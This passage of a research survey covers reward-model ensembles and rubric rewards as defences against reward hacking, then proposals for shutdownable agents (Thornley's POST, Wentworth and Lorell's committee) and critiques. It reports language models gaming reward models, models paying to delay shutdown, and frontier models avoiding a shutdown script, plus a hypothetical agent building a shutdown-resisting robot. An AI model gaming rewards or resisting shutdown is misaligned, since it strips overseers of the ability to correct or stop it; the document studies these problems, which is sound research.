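Researchers have tried some of these rules on language models, using committees of reward models, which are reward functions learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. One way to optimise a language model for high scores is to train it further, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A simpler method is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one that scores highest. To check whether the answers really improve, researchers also score them with a "gold" standard that plays no part in the optimisation. This is often a much larger reward model or, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger language model from a different family. If the training score keeps rising while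 the gold score falls, the language model is exploiting errors in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation.

### Five reward models instead of one

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models. All five learned from the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final scoring layer. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the gold standard and supplied the training comparisons. The reward models in the main ensembles had only 44 million parameters each. Because human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues also ran the experiments with a quarter of the comparisons reversed.

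They combined the five scores in three ways:

- the mean;
- the lowest score, which is maximin applied to each answer separately;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement.

The variance penalty would reject option X from the previous section, which one member scores at 100 and the other two at −5. With λ = 0.5, X gets 30 − 1,225 = −1,195, and the ordinary improvement O, at (2, 2, 2), gets 2. But the penalty can also reject an option that dominates O, such as one at (10, 2, 2), which gets about −2.4.

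*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats all three rules as approximations or limits of one expression. A standard formula with this property is −(1/α) × ln(average of e^(−αr)), where r is each ensemble member's score. It approaches the mean as α approaches 0, is roughly the mean minus α/2 times the variance when α is small, and approaches the lowest score as α grows. Unlike the variance penalty, this formula never gives a lower value when a member's score rises.

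In best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 answers per question. With correct comparisons, all three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With a quarter of the comparisons reversed, the gain reached about 75%, but the mean began to overoptimise, while the lowest score and the variance penalty did not, even at 12,500 answers.

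Reinforcement learning was a harder test. Without a drift penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't prevent it. Adding a small drift penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. With the noisy comparisons, the variance between the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. Training on the mean had evidently let the language model move towards answers that only some members overrated.

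Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well. An ensemble can also use less compute if its members share a model. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one shared model with three scoring layers reached gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using real human comparisons. They made the ensemble members more varied by repeating pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times on the comparisons. This let them build ensembles of five whose members either shared a pretraining run or each had their own.

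Reward models that look equally good can disagree a lot under optimisation. The largest models all judged about 71% of ordinary pairs of summaries correctly. But when picking the best of 16 new summaries, pairs of models chose the same one only 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run, and 40% if they didn't.

Taking the lowest score also requires a common zero, as it does for the doctor. Comparisons determine only the differences between the scores of answers to the same question, so each member's scores for that question could include a different arbitrary constant. The lowest score would then depend on these constants. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a training term that pulled the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

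The next table shows how well the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries. The win rate is the share of cases in which a still larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the original language model.

| Reward models | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with separate pretraining | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Five with shared pretraining | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
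| One (average) | 85.3% | – | – |

Separate pretraining mattered more than the choice of rule. With the smallest reward models, the cautious rules scored slightly higher on this task (73.1% and 72.7%) than the mean (72.1%).

Eisenstein and colleagues also increased the optimisation in reinforcement learning by lowering the drift penalty. These are the larger reward model's scores for answers from language models trained on the smallest reward models:

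| Reward models and rule | Assistant, penalty 0.05 | Assistant, penalty 0.025 | Summaries, penalty 0.03 | Summaries, penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.03 | −0.35 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Shared pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 | −0.39 | −1.19 |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Separate pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 | −0.25 | −0.96 |

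Quality fell under every rule. At the lowest penalties, the mean of separately pretrained members gave the highest final quality on both tasks, with the median close behind. When the members shared a pretraining run, penalising disagreement worked better than taking the mean. The members in Coste and colleagues' experiments also shared a pretraining run, which may partly explain why caution helped more there. The differences between rules are small, though, and another training run might change their order.

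With larger reward models, the separately pretrained ensembles showed no such decline on this measure. But a second evaluator, a language model not trained on the comparisons, detected more reward hacking. The main evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it probably shared some of their errors.

Ensembles reduced reward hacking, but some errors persisted however the scores were combined. About 8% of the answers in the assistant data were lists, but after training on an ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. All the ensemble members rewarded these patterns, just as all three members overrate option S.

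### Judges from different model families

Reward models from different developers might share fewer errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on school maths problems. The reward was the model's own estimate of the probability that each answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result from training on the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed as the model filled its answers with empty assurances that they had to be right.

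Rentschler and Roberts then used four judges from different model families, including the model in training, and averaged the logarithms of their probabilities. This ranks answers by the product of the probabilities, as in Nash bargaining with a disagreement point of zero, so one very low probability can greatly lower an answer's score. Accuracy still collapsed. When the judge was shown the true answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it slipped only slightly.

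Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measured how much independent information a group of judges provides. If the errors of J judges have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges counted as only about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than two. Independent errors cancel out, but as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also proves, a larger ensemble only converges on whatever bias its members share.

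Afrin and Shihab also compared six rules for picking one of 32 attempts at a maths problem, including using only the best single judge. With five judges, choosing by the mean score gave a correct attempt for 12 of 120 problems. Choosing by the lowest score gave 13, as did penalising disagreement, and using the best single judge gave 9. A perfect judge would have given 44. No rule differed reliably from the mean, but the test was weak because the small language model that wrote the attempts was right only 3% of the time.

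### Adding up explicit criteria

Some developers replace a general reward model with a checklist of criteria, known as a rubric. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of these judgments. Each criterion can be treated as one utility function in the set.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on such sums and had three stronger judges check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With a weak training judge on medical questions, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. The rise was about the same for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With a strong training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, but judges that didn't use the checklist still preferred the untrained model. Training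 had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether the sum is part of the problem. It keeps the wording of the medical criteria and changes only how they are combined. One version sorts the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Since each criterion scores 0 or 1, this is maximin within each group and a weighted sum across groups. The gold standard is a separate set of physician-written criteria about whether the answer gets the important decision right. A language model applied both sets.

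| Training reward | Score on checklist criteria | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups that must be met in full | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing an urgent decision by adding easy advice. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum replied with about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. A version with answers 42% shorter still scored only 27.1 on the physicians' criteria, so length alone wasn't the cause. Grouping criteria weakens the incentive to add easy advice, because an answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Easy advice therefore gains little if the answer will probably miss the urgent decision in the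 same group.

A more elaborate version, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a single requirement and adds a condition that cancels its credit. In a separate set of training runs, it held up longer than the sum:

| Training steps | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35.9 | 50.3 |
| 300 | 23.8 | 35.3 |

Giving partial credit for a group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so these results don't show that a strict minimum is best. The results also depend on the subject, since in writing tasks, training on the weighted sum improved the answers on the equivalent measure.

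### When the members are groups of people

A single gold standard makes less sense when the reward models represent people who want different things. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, sorted annotators into groups by their choices, fitted a reward model to each group, and trained the language model to maximise the lowest expected score among the groups. In one experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. Training on a single pooled reward model produced very positive text but ignored conciseness. The paper also proves a lower bound on the pooled model's error for a group, which rises as the group's share shrinks or its preferences become more distinctive.

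Maximin helps a minority only if the minority's reward model is accurate. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The minority's scores came close to the majority's only when it made up at least about 20% of the annotators. Smaller groups supplied too few comparisons to train an accurate reward model.

Their own method keeps the maximin objective but learns a set of common traits from everyone's comparisons. It then needs each group's comparisons only to estimate how much weight the group gives each trait. In tests on sentiment, mathematics and dialogue, this raised the win rate by up to 20% compared with MaxMin-RLHF, and it helped most when the minority was small. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) addresses the same shortage of data by choosing whose feedback to collect.

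That paper also describes a 2024 method by Zhong and colleagues that can train one model to maximise the sum of the groups' rewards, the lowest reward, or the product of the rewards (Nash welfare). The doctor's options show how much the choice of objective can matter. Suppose 90% of people have member 1's utility function, 10% have member 2's, and lotteries are available.

| Rule | Choice | Majority's score | Minority's score | Average score |
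|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over people | A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Nash welfare over people | A with probability 0.9, otherwise B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Maximin | Fair coin between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Maximin raises the minority's score by 0.5 but lowers the average by 0.4. The average would fall much less if there were a good compromise, such as an option that scored 0.85 for both groups.

Voting gives the minority less protection. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that ordinary pooled training can behave like a Borda count, and lists maximal lotteries among the alternatives. A maximal lottery is a mixture of options that no other option beats in an average majority vote. It gives each option a one-third chance for the three theories that rank X, Y and Z in a circle, but it always picks A when a 90% majority favors A. The survey notes that some links between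 voting theory and RLHF are not yet settled practice.

Adjusting the groups' weights during training may be a reasonable compromise. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) studies training in which groups don't have to pool their data. Weights based on how well the model had matched each group's preferences so far gave the fairest results, and overall scores remained competitive. The tests used only multiple-choice questions.

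### Soft maximin and values without a gold score

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent has several separate rewards. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops a way to solve even strict maximin in this setting using weighted sums. For each set of weights, we find the highest weighted sum the agent can achieve, then choose the weights that make this maximum as low as possible. For the doctor, the maximum is the larger of w and 1 − w, which is lowest at w = 0.5. Its value there is 0.5, the same as each member gets from a fair coin. But the weights alone don't give the doctor a policy, because A and B tie at w = 0.5 and only an even mixture of them satisfies maximin.

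Soft maximin did well in the grid puzzles of Smith and colleagues, where SFELLA beat a linear sum in three of the four puzzles. But the researchers specified the rewards by hand, so the puzzles tested how well each rule balanced two objectives, not how well it resisted errors in a learned reward model.

None of these experiments used a committee quite like the doctor's. The members of an ensemble are noisy estimates of one target, and the members in the group experiments estimate what people want, so more data can correct both. If honesty and kindness have no common ranking, no gold score could show that the doctor should have chosen A over B. Researchers could still give each value its own gold standard, then check whether stronger optimisation leads to options that are dominated on those standards.

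## Incomplete preferences as a way to keep AI agents open to shutdown

An agent can pursue almost any goal better if it stays switched on. An AI agent with the wrong goals might therefore try to stop people from turning it off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. The shutdown problem, as Thornley formulates it, is to design an agent that

- shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button;
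- doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
- otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Thornley proved in 2024 that these demands are hard to combine. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates the main theorem. An agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely. It will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one to what it expects after one, and it will try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it prefers a higher chance of a better result, and that it doesn't mind interfering with the button as such. Benavoli and colleagues summarise a second result, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these two preferences.

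An agent with complete preferences can avoid preferring either earlier or later shutdown only if it is exactly indifferent between them, and a slightly better task to carry on with would end that indifference. A gap in the agent's preferences, where it can't compare two options, can survive such an improvement. The doctor can't compare the blunt truth A with the comforting falsehood B, and still can't after a small improvement to A. Thornley proposes creating a gap of this kind between earlier and later shutdown.

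### Preferences only between equal lengths

A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has many preferences between trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it sometimes chooses each.

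This seems to imply that the agent would sometimes resist shutdown at random. Thornley answers that a competent agent never chooses directly between lengths, because it considers every length possible and its actions only make some more likely than others. If it gave a length zero probability, no evidence could change its mind, and it would accept absurd bets against that length.

He therefore extends POST to lotteries. The agent has a preference between two lotteries only if they give some chance to exactly the same lengths. He derives this partly from Negative Dominance, a condition the doctor's committee violates by preferring a coin toss to the half-truth. He then adds the condition that an agent with no preference between lengths shouldn't give anything up to make one more likely. Similarly, if a wheel decided your ice cream flavour and you had no preference among the flavours, you wouldn't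 bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

These conditions imply what Thornley calls Neutrality. Suppose X and Y can lead to the same lengths. If X is at least as good as Y given each length, and better given at least one, the agent always chooses X. The table applies this to three of his examples, each with two possible shutdown times. Outcomes are measured in paperclips in the first example and in dollars for the user in the others.

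| Option | Chance of later shutdown | Total with early shutdown | Total with later shutdown | Expected total | Sum of the two totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist | 90% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Exploit | 99% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Invest | 99% | 0 | 3 | 2.97 | 3 |
| Work | 99% | 1 | 101 | 100 | 102 |
| Steal | 1% | 2 | 102 | 3 | 104 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips will resist shutdown, because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. A neutral agent will allow shutdown, because it would make one fewer paperclip by resisting, however long it runs. Thornley thinks resisting nearly always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have put towards its goal.

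A set of utility functions can satisfy POST and still permit the agent to resist shutdown. Suppose each function scores a trajectory by its paperclips plus a bonus c for the later shutdown, and the set contains a function for every real number c. This set satisfies POST because, for any two trajectories of different lengths, some functions rank the longer one higher and others the shorter. But Allow scores 1.2 + 0.1c and Resist scores 1.8 + 0.9c, so functions with c above −0.75 rank Resist higher and those with c below −0.75 rank Allow higher. The options are therefore incomparable, and maximality permits both. To rule out resisting, POST needs the neutrality condition as well. Thornley shows that neutral agents violate Independence, so the multi-utility theorem doesn't apply to them.

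Neutrality is still a kind of dominance, but each member of the set now corresponds to a possible time of shutdown and scores options on the assumption that shutdown will come then. Resist scores worse under both members.

### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality doesn't settle the choice between Exploit and Invest, because Exploit is better with early shutdown and Invest with later shutdown. In a paper he revised in July 2026, Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a stronger result, Neutrality+: the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. If X and Y can lead to the same finite set of lengths, it chooses X over Y whenever

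Σ uₗ(Xₗ) > Σ uₗ(Yₗ),

where Xₗ is what X offers given length l, and uₗ is the agent's utility function for trajectories of that length. In other words, it adds up the members.

The sum needs a common scale, which Thornley has the designers set through training. Suppose one coin toss gives either an early shutdown with an extra dollar or a later shutdown without it. A second toss gives either an early shutdown without the dollar or a later shutdown with it. If the designers train the agent to be indifferent between the tosses, the dollar counts equally whether shutdown comes early or late. They could also make the dollar count for less at one of those times, so that the agent acts as if shutdown at that time were less likely.

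The proof assumes that preferences are transitive and that swapping one part of a lottery for an equally good part makes no difference. For example, Invest has totals of (0, 3) and Exploit has totals of (1, 1). By Neutrality, the agent prefers Invest to a lottery with an even chance of each length and totals of (0, 2.4). Because a dollar counts equally at both lengths, the agent is indifferent between that lottery and one with totals of (1.2, 1.2), which moves 1.2 from the later total to the earlier one. By Neutrality again, the agent prefers this second lottery to Exploit. So the agent prefers Invest to Exploit.

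Such an agent behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die. They would still save money, but they wouldn't spend any on trying to live longer. They might also be reckless, as the agent is in the last example. It steals because stealing pays a dollar more at either length, even though this leaves the user with an expected $3 instead of $100. Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but he answers that the agent lets people shut it down, so they can retrain it to care about not stealing.

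The agent can still have reason to avoid some dangers. Thornley measures a trajectory's length only up to the point where the agent receives a shutdown signal. Being hit by a car doesn't change that length, so a robot crossing a road has a reason to wait for a gap in the traffic.

An agent that satisfies POST might still happen to build a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button. Thornley would guard against this by having several buttons. The agent might also create other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley expects that copies of the agent would be neutral too and that non-neutral successors would be difficult to make, but POST doesn't guarantee either.

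A subtler problem is that the agent may try to "manage the news". Suppose it will have made $2 by the end of the second period, and a coin toss decides what comes next. After heads, it will work a third period and make nothing more. After tails, people will probably shut it down before the third period, but if they don't, it will make another $3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown only after tails, raising its chance of continuing after tails from 20% to 80%. Tails then accounts for more of the cases in which the agent reaches the third period, so the expected total in those cases rises from $2.50 to $3.33. The agent would build the robot if it were free. If it cost $1, the expected totals for the two-period and three-period outcomes would add up to about $3.33, down from $4.50 without the robot, and the agent wouldn't build it. Thornley expects such schemes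 to be costly in practice, and expects a neutral agent to choose the cheapest version, which people could probably spot.

### Rewarding varied choices

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and four co-authors introduced a reward function for training agents to satisfy POST and tested it on simple agents in small grids. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the tests to neural networks and language models.

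The agent faces the same task many times in a row, and each time its reward is

λ^(n − t/k) × c/m.

Here c is the agent's score on the task and m is the best possible score for the length it chose, so choosing a length with a higher possible score brings no extra reward. The number of earlier rounds is t, the number of available lengths is k, and n is how often the agent has already chosen this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the longer of two lengths in seven of ten earlier rounds. A perfect score now brings a reward of 0.81 if it chooses the longer length again and about 1.23 if it chooses the shorter one. The agent can't tell which round it is in, so it can't alternate between the lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then get the highest score it can.

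In the grids, agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers measured how evenly an agent chose between run lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same one to 1 for an even split. They also measured usefulness, the share of the best possible score for the length it chose. On unfamiliar grids, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0 for evenness and 0.67 or 0.64 for usefulness, depending on the training algorithm. With the new reward, evenness rose to 0.75 or 0.77 and usefulness to 0.74. The ordinary agents did better on the grids they had trained on, so the researchers suspect that random choices prevented overfitting.

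An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported that the new reward roughly halved the probability of language models influencing shutdown, from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The researchers later found that these results were partly due to the order of the options. They reran the experiments with larger models, shuffled the options, had the models reason before each answer, and published the new results in October 2026.

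The researchers trained four models on 2,048 prompts about when to shut down and how good a piece of work to deliver. A typical prompt offered better or worse work with earlier or later shutdown, and the models were trained to choose randomly between the two better options. The more important test used a kind of prompt the models hadn't trained on. In one, a legal summary would score 3 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late, with a 35% chance of late shutdown. The model could raise that chance to 75% by writing a script to manage its running time, but the scores would drop to 1 and 7. Writing the script increases the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would refuse because it loses 2 points whether shutdown comes early or late. The researchers also wrote 300 similar prompts, all with a small expected gain.

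The table gives the averages from the updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary training and the second for the new reward.

| Model | Evenness of choice | Paid to delay shutdown | Paid when the gain was small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
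| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or higher. The change wasn't just noise. The models still influenced shutdown at least 95% of the time when doing so improved their scores, and at most 8% of the time when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each length. Random answering also couldn't have pushed two of the models below 50% in the last column.

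Even so, the models learned the behaviour they trained on much better than the behaviour Thornley wants it to produce. On the main test, all four still paid to delay shutdown in at least about two-thirds of their answers. They chose fairly evenly between lengths but paid to change the odds, which Thornley expects competent agents not to do. Larger models may behave as he expects, but for now designers can't assume that an agent with the right gaps in its preferences will also refuse to pay. The researchers plan to train for Neutrality directly. They also need to test agents that act in realistic settings, since these models only answered questions about hypothetical shutdowns.

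### Two members who disagree about the button

Wentworth and Lorell have proposed an agent whose plans must be approved by a committee of two members, each with a veto. The first member judges every plan by how well the agent would do its task, as if something outside the agent's control will keep the shutdown button unpressed. The second judges every plan by how properly the agent would shut down, as if something outside the agent's control will press the button.

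Each member treats the button's state as fixed, so neither would give up anything to influence it. They would also agree that member 1 should control the agent if nobody presses the button, and member 2 if somebody does. Each expects to win this bet, like Alice and Bob when they bet on the colour of the cake. Ideally, the agent then works until someone presses the button, then shuts down.

Bargaining doesn't produce this result without the assumptions about the button. The forum post *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* considers an agent that maximises the expected product of a task score and a shutdown score. If the shutdown score is 0 whenever the agent ignores the button, the agent always obeys a press, but it still has a reason to influence whether the press happens. Suppose the product will be 0.2 after a press and 0.8 without one, and a press is 50%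 likely. The average is then 0.5. If the agent could cut the chance of a press to 10% by lowering both products by 0.1, it would do so, because the average would rise to 0.64. If the product were higher after a press, the agent would have a reason to cause one.

The standard Nash solution, which multiplies the members' expected scores instead of averaging the product of their scores, doesn't help. If the shutdown score is 1 whenever the agent responds correctly, the agent maximises its expected task score, which is usually higher if nobody presses the button.

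The post doesn't claim to refute Wentworth and Lorell, because its bargainers use realistic probabilities for the button. Wentworth gave a similar answer to critics who imagined the agent gaining control of the button. Neither member would see any use for that control, because neither believes the agent can affect whether the button is pressed.

This assumption also removes the incentive to manage the news. Thornley's agent conditions on having reached the third period, and the robot changes what that implies about the coin. A member in Wentworth and Lorell's design instead calculates as if something forced the agent to continue, whichever way the coin landed. Heads and tails remain equally likely, so the expected total is $3.50 with or without the robot.

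The drawback is that the members act on beliefs that may be badly wrong. For example, the agent would bet that the button's state doesn't depend on whether a person presses it, and would lose to anyone who knows that it does. Wentworth accepted Thornley's point that such mistaken beliefs are a disadvantage. Neutral agents can have accurate beliefs about shutdown because they ignore the probabilities only when they choose.

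Thornley also worried that member 2 would veto every long-term investment, since it expects an early shutdown. Wentworth replied that the two members can value outcomes quite differently, so member 2 needn't object. Designers still have to write a utility function for shutting down properly and choose a default action for when the members disagree. If the default is to do nothing, which seems safe, member 2 must sometimes prefer another action, or it will veto all useful work.

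### Whether the gaps last

If the members of a committee can sign contracts, they have a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. That argument threatens Thornley's design less than one might expect, because a Neutrality+ agent has few gaps left when it starts work. Every option it faces at that point gives some chance to the same lengths, and it can rank all those options. The gaps matter during training, when the agent learns from them to ignore the probabilities of different lengths.

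An agent that violates Independence may be open to money pumps. It might change its own preferences to avoid them, and could then become willing to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that agents will find that modifying themselves is difficult and takes a lot of resources, and that a neutral agent would do so in the way that uses the fewest resources, without spending more to hide it. This reply is plausible if developers control the agent's training, but less reassuring if the agent does much of their research, since changing an AI system's preferences might then be part of its job.

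### What the protection costs

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents perform too poorly. He compares a neutral agent to someone who argues that they shouldn't pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather have kept the money. That person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent ignores that it could collect more coins by running for longer. In a grid where pressing a button lets the agent run for longer, an ordinary agent presses it every time, while a POST-agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it could collect in the extra time.

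Thornley replies to such comparisons that the taxpayer prefers freedom to jail, while a POST-agent has no such preference between trajectories of different lengths. So the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards. But Thorstad objects that the agent's users may want the coins, and Thornley's reply doesn't help them.

The size of the loss depends on the situation. When there are two possible running times, an agent that picks each half the time still collects at least half the coins an ordinary agent would, but there is no limit on how many coins it can miss. An agent that steals instead of working loses its user 97% of the expected money. The agent loses nothing when it can't affect its shutdown time, and users can extend its running time themselves if they think the work is worth it. The usefulness score can't measure the loss, because it compares the agent only with others that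 run for the same length of time.

Thorstad also doubts that the loss is necessary. His dog wants to eat disgusting things off the street, but drops them when told to. Similarly, an AI agent might want to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then take the request as a sign that something is going wrong. Thornley's theorem doesn't exclude such an agent, because the theorem concerns what the agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop.

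The experimental evidence Thorstad reviews is mixed. Schlatter and colleagues told 13 models, partway through a series of maths problems, that a script was about to shut them down. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, three of the most capable models, avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In later tests, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Confusion about instructions therefore probably explains much of the behaviour. But Benavoli and colleagues point out that most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over other instructions.

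POST is meant as a failsafe for agents whose other training has failed. An agent that cares what people want doesn't need it, but one that only pretends to care wouldn't stop just because people asked. So whether POST is worth the loss depends on how likely developers are to build the second kind without noticing. Thornley thinks POST should be easier to train than good values, since it is simple and anyone can observe a trajectory's length, but nobody has yet compared the two.

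In the title of their paper, Benavoli and colleagues say that AI safety "requires" incomplete preferences, but they mean the preferences of the human whose choices the robot learns from. Their argument therefore doesn't support Thornley's design in particular. They propose to solve the shutdown problem by giving the shutdown instruction strict priority over the task. If the human says "shut down", no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying, which violates Continuity.

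Strict priority avoids the random choices and the false beliefs, but it brings back fanaticism. If the agent judges its actions by their expected results, even a one-in-a-billion difference in the chance of disobeying outweighs everything about the task. Almost any two actions differ by at least that much, so the agent might never consider its task. A designer could ignore differences below some threshold, but would have to decide how much risk of disobedience to accept. The priority also protects people only if the agent has learned it correctly, and Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.
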